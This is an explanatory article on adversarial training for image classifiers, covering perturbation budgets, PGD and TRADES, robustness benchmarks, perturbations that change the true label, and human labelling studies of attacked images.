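# Perturbation budgets, label-changing perturbations and learned features in adversarial training

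## Adversarial training and the perturbation budget

Adversarial training trains a classifier to give the same answer when someone alters the input slightly. For every training input, an algorithm searches for a small alteration that the current classifier handles badly, and the classifier trains on the altered input with the original label. The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how large the alteration may be. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in a picture's pixel values and output a score for each class on a fixed list ("cat", "truck" and so on). The class with the highest score is the prediction.

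Adversarial training is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets them wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda to fool GoogLeNet, a network for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). They moved each pixel value by 0.007 in whichever direction increased the network's error. A change of 0.007 is roughly the smallest that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture still looks like the same panda, but the network classified it as a gibbon (*Adversarial Examples*, a 2017 survey).

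The recipe, which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method, fits on one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its label, θ is the network's weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The method uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction.

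Why should such tiny moves matter? Goodfellow and colleagues explain it with a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the average size of a weight is m and every input value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε·m·n. The shift grows with n while the largest single change stays at ε, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. (Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to it for the same thing to happen.)

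Random noise of the same size affects a network's output much less because its positive and negative changes mostly cancel. On MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25 caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of test images. After training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, the error on attacked images fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training therefore has to search for harmful perturbations, since random noise is unlikely to produce them.

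### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation budget requires a way to measure the size of a change, usually one of three norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them for images roughly as follows. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that differ.

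CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. The customary ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is then 0.031, or about 3% of the range. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values by that much, the change has an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 and an ℓ0 size of 1,024, the total number of pixels.

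The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. This allows a change of only 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly over the image, but a change of half the range if applied to a single value, which is far outside the ℓ∞ budget. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so a claim that a model is robust must specify both the norm and the size of the budget.

None of the three metrics closely matches how similar two images look to people, and Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance metric does so perfectly. For example, brightening a whole picture evenly by 8/255 uses exactly the same ℓ∞ budget as drawing a faint outline of another animal on it at 8/255.

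### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training data small. Mądry and colleagues put an adversary inside the average:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

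The inner maximization is an attack that finds the perturbation δ within the budget that maximizes the loss on an image, with the label y held fixed. The outer minimization is training, which chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss small on average.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), in effect the fast gradient sign method in many small steps. For one training image under an ℓ∞ budget, the procedure goes like this:

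1. Start at a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel value a random amount between −ε and +ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current altered image, and move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project back into the budget: wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, set it to the nearest permitted value. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
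4. Update the network's weights to lower the loss on the resulting image, with the original label.

Suppose a pixel value is 100 on the 0–255 scale and ε is 8, so that anything from 92 to 108 is within the budget. The random start puts it at 103. With steps of 2 and a gradient that stays positive, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection pulls back to 108. (For an ℓ2 budget the step follows the gradient itself rather than its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole change to the permitted length.)

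Mądry and colleagues used these settings for CIFAR-10, with seven steps per image. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) follow a later recipe with ten steps of 2/255. They estimate that the extra gradients make each training iteration take nine times as much compute.

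To test how close PGD comes to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledge that an isolated, much worse alteration could still exist, but the result suggests that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find one. Single-step attacks work poorly for training at large budgets. Networks trained only against the fast gradient sign method overfitted to the narrow range of images it produces and had no robustness to PGD.

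On MNIST, an ordinarily trained network got 99.2% of clean test images right, but only 6.4% after a single-step attack at ε = 0.3. The adversarially trained network got 98.8% right on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack tested. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained network got 87.3% right on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Ordinary training had reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the gain in robustness came with a loss of clean accuracy. Very small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

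### TRADES

The most common variant is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from an identity. A model fails on an image, in the robust sense, either because it already misclassifies the clean image, or because it classifies the clean image correctly but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction switches. The robust error is therefore the sum of the natural error and what they call the boundary error, and TRADES gives each its own term:

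min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output for the clean image and f(x′) its output for the altered one. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second measures the worst-case disagreement between the two outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. β (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ) sets the weight of this disagreement relative to errors on clean images.

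Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network with β = 6 reached 56.6% under attack and 84.9% on clean images.

The second term contains no label, so training can also use unlabelled images. TRADES still makes an assumption about labels, because it pushes the output for x′ towards the output for x everywhere within the budget, which is only a good idea if x and x′ belong to the same class.

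### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that still get their original label when an attacker may alter them within a stated budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images that still get their original label. This gives only an upper bound, since a better attack might have succeeded on some of those images too. A weak or badly tuned attack therefore makes a model look robust when it is not.

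The standard remedy is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, assembled from four attacks that need no tuning:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm with a loss that ignores the overall scale of the network's scores (if the scores are very large, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and PGD has nothing to follow);
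- FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the prediction;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all, only random search.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran this test, AutoAttack, on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64% to zero. Adversarial training held up much better. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, and the TRADES model fell from 56.4% to 53.1%.

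RobustBench is a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark in the field. The leaderboard excludes models that tend to defeat attacks without being robust, such as those with zero gradients or random components. Its best CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 had a robust accuracy of about 66.6% at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024, with a training set that included 300 million synthetic images.

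### The customary budgets and the assumption behind them

The table lists the most common budgets. The last column converts each budget to the other norm for ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Dataset | Norm | Budget | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 30% of the range per value; ℓ2 length up to 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 3.1% of the range per value; ℓ2 length up to 1.74 |
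| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 1.6% of the range per value; ℓ2 length up to 6.1 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 3 | about 2/255 per value if spread evenly |

Goodfellow and colleagues first based the perturbation budget on the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than that. This argument doesn't justify a budget as large as 8/255. For MNIST, they argued that each pixel is more or less "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should cope with changes spanning a range of 0.5 (0.25 either way), and people can still read the altered digits.

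Mądry and colleagues used a slightly larger budget on MNIST, 0.3, and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10. They do not derive either figure in their main text, and require only that the permitted changes capture perceptual similarity. They do note that a budget above 0.5 per pixel is too large, because an attacker could then turn any image into a uniform grey square. RobustBench later adopted thresholds from the literature, on the understanding that the true label should stay the same within them. The budgets thus come from reasonable judgement and custom rather than from measuring, image by image, how much change it takes to turn one class into another.

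Adversarial training assumes that for every training image x with label y, and every alteration δ within the budget, a person looking at x + δ would still call it y. No person checks this during training. Instead, as Goodfellow and colleagues describe it, a "heuristic labeler" copies labels from nearby points. Robust accuracy relies on the same assumption, since it counts only the original label as correct. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the assumption fails for some CIFAR-10 images even at 8/255.

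## When a perturbation changes the true label

To decide whether a perturbation has changed an image's true label, someone has to label the perturbed image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) assume a labelling oracle, O, which takes any possible image, including ones no camera would produce, and returns either its true label or ⊥, meaning "no class". For handwritten digits, O represents people who sort images into the ten digits and reject any they can't read. The oracle is an idealization because experiments use a panel of people instead, and they sometimes disagree.

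The label-change distance of an image x with label y is the size of the smallest alteration that moves it into another class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

The value of ε*(x) depends on the image and the norm. A perturbation that only ruins the image doesn't count as a label change, because the oracle then returns ⊥.

Upper bounds on ε*(x) are easy to find because any image of another class provides one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that for at least half of MNIST digits, the closest image with a different label is at an ℓ2 distance of less than 9. Lower bounds are much harder to establish because they cover every perturbation up to some size, and no panel can look at them all.

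### Three calculations

With pixel values from 0 to 1, no value is more than 0.5 from mid-grey, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into the uniform grey square that Mądry and colleagues warned about. The oracle's answer for that square is ⊥, so this isn't a label-changing perturbation, but it does cap robust accuracy. A classifier gives the grey square one label, and the attacker can use the square against images of every other class. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends checking that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing at large budgets, and *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) uses the grey square as evidence that the published evaluation of the Sabre defence was faulty.

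A slightly larger budget does change labels. With a budget of 0.6, an attacker can set every pixel to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever its original value, and so can draw any picture at a fifth of full contrast. If people can recognize pictures at that contrast, as they usually can, ε*(x) is at most 0.6 for every image.

In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaces the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm is imperceptible.

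A change of length 19 can replace a patch of roughly 37 by 37 pixels, or 2.7% of a 224 by 224 image, if the replaced colour values change by 0.3 on average. The squared length, 361, is the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Each replaced value adds about 0.09 to that sum, so the change can replace about 4,000 values, or 1,340 pixels with three values each. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that any image dataset with small objects will contain images whose true label can be changed this way. At the same rate, the customary ImageNet budget of 3 covers only 33 pixels, a patch about six pixels wide, which is too small to hide most objects.

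Large ℓ∞ changes can also be meaningful if they form a pattern. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work by Co and colleagues that used a change of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget. The change made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class.

### Two kinds of adversarial example

A model can fail by changing its prediction when the true label stays the same, or by keeping its prediction when the true label changes. Both definitions below start from a clean image that the model classifies correctly and limit the perturbation to a budget ε.

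| | Sensitivity-based adversarial example | Invariance-based adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| True label | stays the same | changes to another class (not ⊥) |
| Predicted label | changes | stays the same |
| Example | a panda with faint noise, classified as a gibbon | a goldfinch replaced by a pineapple, still classified as a goldfinch |

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) explicitly require that a sensitivity-based example keep its true label. Tramèr and colleagues require only that the prediction change within the budget, as is common, and state as an assumption that the true label stays the same. If this assumption is false, a model counts as fooled even when it correctly changes its prediction to match a new true label. Invariance-based examples exist only beyond the budget if the assumption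 holds.

The invariance-based definition must include a budget because without one the attack is trivial. To attack a picture of an 8, an attacker could pick any unaltered picture of a 3 that the model mistakes for an 8 and call it an altered version of the original picture.

Protecting a classifier against one kind of failure does not protect it against the other. Jacobsen and colleagues point out the extreme case of a classifier that always predicts the same class. No perturbation changes its prediction, so it has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples, but it misses every change in the true class.

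They also construct a less extreme case, in which the task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures each point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates, and it is nearly perfect on ordinary test points. In a sensitivity-based attack, the attacker takes a point on the outer sphere and shifts some of its length into the ten coordinates that the classifier ignores. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now places it on the inner one. In an invariance-based attack, the attacker takes a point on the inner sphere and adds length in those ten coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, and the prediction doesn't change. The first attack works only on points from the outer sphere and the second only on points from the inner one, so a researcher who tried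 just one type would miss the weakness that the other exploits.

### Distance-oracle misalignment

A budget would separate harmless changes from label-changing ones if the harmless ones were always smaller. Tramèr and colleagues formalize this condition by calling a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same true label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. Pixel norms are misaligned because two photographs of goldfinches can differ in nearly every pixel, while the goldfinch and the pineapple above differ in a small patch.

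Misalignment creates a dilemma for adversarial training. Suppose that ε*(x) for the goldfinch photograph is exactly 19 in the ℓ2 norm (it could be lower). Some changes longer than 19 are harmless, such as random noise of length 20.

No budget for this image rules out both sensitivity-based and invariance-based examples. With a budget of 18, training doesn't constrain the model's answer for an image 20 away, so the model may misclassify a harmless alteration of that size. That would be a sensitivity-based example, though one outside the budget. With a budget of 20, the permitted changes include the pineapple. A model that is robust within this budget must classify the pineapple as a goldfinch, which makes the pineapple an invariance-based example.

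The argument is a much stronger objection to budgets that are too large than to small ones. If the budget exceeds ε*(x), any model that is robust at x must give a wrong answer. The model can still make mistakes under a smaller budget, but better training or more data might prevent them.

In practice, one budget also has to work for every point in a dataset. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) shows why this is difficult, using two points close to each other on opposite sides of a class boundary and a third point far from the boundary. A large budget makes the regions around the two close points overlap, and no classifier can give the overlap both labels. A small budget avoids this but gives up robustness that was possible at the third point.

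Could researchers solve the problem by finding a better distance? Tramèr and colleagues prove, in their Lemma 4, that building a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof works in both directions:

1. Suppose that someone has an aligned distance. Take one correctly labelled example of each class, and give any new image the label of the closest example. By the definition of alignment, the example from the image's own class is closer than all the others, so the answer is always right. For ImageNet, 1,000 labelled pictures would be enough.
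2. Suppose instead that someone has a perfect classifier. Set the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and to 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

The lemma rules out the shortcut of writing down a distance that captures meaning perfectly and then using it to train a perfect classifier, because anyone who had the distance would already have the classifier. It doesn't rule out imperfect distances that are better than pixel norms, or show that every useful budget is too large. Alignment is very strict, since it requires every goldfinch photograph to be closer to x than any pineapple photograph is. Training at x is safe as long as no permitted alteration changes the true label, and a small enough budget in an ordinary pixel norm can ensure that.

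### What counts as an error

If a perturbation within the budget can change the true label, the meaning of "robust" depends on which answer counts as correct for the perturbed input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three conventions in the literature. Some researchers compare the model's prediction for the perturbed input x′ with its prediction for the original input x, some with the true label of x, and some with the true label of x′. The conventions agree if the model is right about x and no permitted perturbation changes the true label. Agreement with the model's prediction for x is a weak requirement by itself, since a classifier that always predicts one class satisfies it. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) rejects this convention for that reason.

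Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, give names to the other two. Write h for the classifier, c for the true labelling, and B(x) for the ball around x, meaning all inputs within the budget:

constant-in-the-ball risk = Pr over x [ h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z in B(x) ]

exact-in-the-ball risk = Pr over x [ h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in B(x) ]

The formulas for constant-in-the-ball risk and exact-in-the-ball risk differ in one letter. The first uses the original label everywhere in the ball, while the second uses the true label at each point. The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues and the robust accuracy on RobustBench also use the original label throughout the ball.

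Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, propose a definition between these two. They count an alteration as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives x and x′ the same label and the model gets x right but x′ wrong. Alterations that change the true label drop out of the count altogether. For an image that the model classifies correctly before the attack, the definitions compare as follows:

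| After an alteration within the budget | Constant-in-the-ball | Suggala and colleagues | Exact-in-the-ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label stays, prediction changes | error | error | error |
| True label changes, prediction stays | correct | not counted | error |
| True label changes, prediction follows it | error | not counted | correct |

Only exact-in-the-ball risk penalizes invariance-based examples. Constant-in-the-ball risk rewards them.

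Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, a perfect classifier can have a high risk. Gourdeau and colleagues use inputs that are strings of zeros and ones, with a budget of one flipped bit. If the true label depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, every flip changes it, so the perfect classifier has a risk of 1. If all strings are equally likely, a classifier that ignores its input and always answers "odd" has a risk of only 1/2, according to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023). This also happens with less contrived rules. If the label is "yes" exactly when the first three bits are all ones, the perfect classifier has a risk of 1/2, while one that always answers "no" has a risk of 1/8.

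Suggala and colleagues worked out when this conflict arises. Under their own definition, the classifiers that minimize clean and adversarial error together also have the lowest possible clean error. Under the original-label definition, the same result requires that the probability of drawing an input whose best label changes within ε be zero, which is a margin condition. They tested this on points in two squares separated by a gap of width 2, where a random 30% of the labels in each square were wrong. A line down the middle of the gap is an optimal classifier, with 30% error. Training with the original-label definition kept the error at 30% for budgets up to 1, the distance from the line to either square. For larger budgets, the error could rise if the adversarial term had a large weight.

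There are still good reasons to keep the original label. Diochnos and colleagues explain that the original-label definition suits a setting where x′ is a corrupted copy of x and the task is to recover the label of x. This definition also needs only the labels in the dataset, whereas exact-in-the-ball risk needs the true label of every altered input. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* recommends the original-label definition when classes are far apart, as with the boats and dogs of CIFAR-10, and the exact-in-the-ball definition when many inputs lie near a boundary, as with MNIST digits that a few strokes would turn into an 8.

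A deeper problem with exact-in-the-ball risk is that it depends on labels the data don't contain. Gourdeau and colleagues demonstrate this with another pair of rules on bit strings. Under one rule the label is the first bit, and under the other it is the second. If the first two bits are equal in all the data, no amount of data can show which rule is true. An attacker who flips one of these bits makes the rules disagree, so any classifier has a risk of at least 1/2 under one rule or the other.

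Another option is to vary the size of the ball. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires a model's prediction to stay constant around x only out to the distance where an ideal predictor's answer would change. This roughly gives each image its own budget, just below ε*(x), and computing that budget requires knowing the ideal predictor.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, show how far the usual objective can substitute for one that follows the true label. They replace single labels with the true probability of each label, and measure errors with a distance between probability distributions. Let C be the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. Then:

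| usual robust error − C | ≤ true-label robust error ≤ usual robust error + C

If labels hardly change within the budget, C is close to zero and the usual error nearly equals the true-label error. If C is large, pushing the usual error below C makes the true-label error rise again, because the model is now smoother than the truth. In a one-dimensional example with C ≈ 0.12, both errors fell for roughly the first 100 training steps. Once the usual error dropped below 0.12, it kept falling while the true-label error rose.

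## How people label perturbed images at the usual budgets

Researchers often call the changes allowed by the usual budgets imperceptible, but few have tested this. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. About a fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

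For adversarial training, whether people would still give a perturbed image its original label matters more than whether they notice the change. Someone can see that a picture of a horse looks odd and still call it a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether people keep the original labels of CIFAR-10 images perturbed at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

### The labelling study

The researchers attacked their most robust model, which classified 93.68% of clean test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The model misclassified 2,629 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of these images at their own pace and marked their confidence in each label as low or high. They then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, was a fourth rater for the attacked versions.

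An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727, or 7.3% of the whole test set, were invalid.

Bartoldson and colleagues call 39% of the invalid images "deceptive", because the model and most of the people gave them the same wrong label. In these images, the attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs. The rest were "ambiguous", with no clear object.

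In terms of the labelling oracle, the attack changed the true label of the deceptive images, and many of the ambiguous ones probably belong under ⊥ ("no class"). So the label-change distance appears to be at most 8/255 for about 284 test images (2.8%). Robust accuracy counts all of these images as errors, even though the model's answer matched the new label.

### What people would score

The three people gave the original label to an average of 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images, or 64%. GPT-4 managed 1,160, or 44%. To estimate a human score for the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also get all 7,371 images that the model had classified correctly under attack:

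(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

They then dropped the 727 invalid images, which leaves 9,273. The people had labelled an average of 1,574 of the 1,902 valid images correctly, so the new scores are:

model: 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%

people: (7,371 + 1,574) / 9,273 = 96.46%

(The averages of 1,675 and 1,574 follow from the published percentages.)

The correction raises the model's score by less than six points. Of the model's 2,629 failures, 72% are on images that at least some raters could still label correctly. Invalid images therefore account for a substantial minority of the errors, but most of the gap between the model and people remains.

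### How far to trust the estimate

Three raters is a very small sample, and all of them were insiders who knew CIFAR-10 and knew the images had been altered. They may have been better than most people at identifying the original class despite an attack, or quicker to suspect one. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and put some of the images in a public online quiz so others could add to the estimate.

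The human score of 90.46% is an upper bound, because nobody labelled the other 7,371 attacked images and the score counts them all as correct. If people got only 98% of those right, the estimate would fall to 89.0%. Some of those images may also be invariance-based adversarial examples, which the benchmark counts as successes.

The attack also didn't cause every human error. On average, the raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. If that means percentage points, they labeled about 89% of the clean versions correctly. The attack would then account for about 6.6 of the 9.5 points between the human score and 100%, and the raters would have made the remaining errors without it. The sample contains many difficult images, since the model's clean accuracy implies it misclassified about 630 of the test images before any attack.

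The corrected human score of 96.46% is partly circular because the raters' own answers determined which images were invalid. Dropping the images they got wrong was bound to raise their score. The validity rule is also lenient, since one confident correct answer makes an image valid even if the other three raters all saw a different animal. The count of 727 invalid images could therefore be too low.

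Despite these problems, at least some of the images are probably invalid. The exact percentages are much less certain than the finding that a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what people see.

### The scaling law

Bartoldson and colleagues had a separate reason to expect a limit near 90%. They had fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The fit used image networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters (adjustable weights), which they trained adversarially on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. For synthetic images that match real ones perfectly in quality, the formula is:

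L(N, D) = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and L is the TRADES loss on test images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the model and the dataset grow, but the constant 0.48 stays. With images from one of the best generators they used, the constant is 0.56.

A straight line converts this loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

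accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

With an infinitely large model and unlimited perfect data, L is 0.48 and accuracy is 89.8%. With the constant for the real generator, accuracy is limited to about 84%.

The fitted exponents imply that ten times as much compute, split optimally between a larger model and more data, removes only about a quarter of the loss above the constant. At 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs, a computer's basic arithmetic steps), the formula predicts a loss of 0.53 with perfect data, or 86% accuracy.

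Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 or AMD MI300 chips. That is up to a billion times the compute used for their best model, which took a little over 10²¹ FLOPs. They conclude that meaningful progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better architectures as well as scale.

The law was useful at the scales Bartoldson and colleagues could test. According to the law, the previous best model was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same compute, they trained a model less than a third of the size on more images, and its robust accuracy was about one point higher. The law also accurately predicted the loss of models trained on two synthetic datasets that they had left out of the fit.

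The 90% limit requires a much longer extrapolation. No model in the study got much above 74% accuracy, so the line from loss to accuracy has to extend about 15 points past the data. A second formula, which handles data quality differently, has a constant of 0.52. The same conversion then gives a limit of 87%.

The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs is even more fragile, because the human score is close to the limit. Taken literally, the first formula never quite reaches 90.46%, and the second levels off well below it. A safer conclusion is that matching people by scaling up current methods seems to require an impractical amount of compute.

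The match between the two limits is consistent with invalid images causing the plateau, but it doesn't show that they do. The constant in the formula reflects every problem that more parameters and data don't fix, which could include weaknesses of this family of networks or of the TRADES loss. The human estimate also relies on images made by attacking a single model, and attacking a more robust one would produce different images.

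### Why the attacked model matters

The definition of the label-change distance doesn't involve a model. But people can only label the perturbed images they are shown, and an attack finds perturbations that fool a particular model. Even if people still give those images their original labels, other perturbations of the same size might change the label.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) recruited 399 people online and divided them into groups that saw unaltered images, images altered by an ordinary attack, or images altered to mislead people as well as the network. The images came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the networks came from Mądry and colleagues. Each person labelled 25 images, shown at their original size and enlarged two and four times.

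Sharif and colleagues changed about 4% of the pixels in MNIST digits (roughly 31 per image) to mislead people as well as models, and participants gave the correct digit only 3% of the time. They report that CIFAR-10 images within commonly used thresholds can also lead people to choose a different class. They stress that this doesn't mean the adversarial examples in earlier papers misled people. The thresholds permit label-changing images, but a given attack may not produce any.

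Attacks on standard models, those without adversarial training, rarely produce perturbations that change how people label an image. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make such an attack work on people. They optimized each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. Their ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, eight times the usual one for ImageNet.

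The 38 participants saw each image for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and then chose between two classes such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on attacked images than on images with the same perturbation turned upside down. The upside-down perturbation is a good control because it degrades the image about as much but no longer lines up with it.

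In another test, with a budget of 40/255, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and be offered only "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than blur the image. But with no time limit, people generally still saw the original class. Elsayed and colleagues therefore conclude that the perturbations fooled hurried viewers without changing the true label.

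*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit and used smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255. Participants saw two altered versions of the same image and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, 389 people saw pairs in which the attack had pushed each image towards a different wrong class. At 2/255, they chose the image pushed towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A neural network not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

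The human bias grew with the budget but stayed small. When people classified one altered image at a time, they made relatively few errors, even at 16/255. So attacks on standard models can slightly bias people's forced choices at the usual budgets, but they seldom change the label people give an image.

Any small effect that perturbations have on people's labels may depend on how researchers set up the test. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and networks on adversarial images. That agreement fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for factors such as which images participants saw and which answers they could choose from.

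Attacks on robust models have a much larger effect on how people label images. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared a standard ImageNet network with three versions of it adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They attacked each network with ℓ2 budgets up to and beyond 30, on images of 224 by 224 pixels. The 119 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and chose from nine kinds of animal.

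At a budget of 30, attacks on the standard network had almost no effect on people's answers, while attacks on the network trained with a budget of 3 changed about 90% of them. Some of those images may have just been hard to recognize, since participants could not answer "none of these". A second experiment gives better evidence that the perturbations showed another class. Each attack targeted a particular animal, and people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, had no measurable effect.

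The untargeted attacks had about the same effect at all viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so haste is an unlikely explanation. People were still more robust than the networks. It typically took about twice as large a perturbation to affect people as much as a second robust network.

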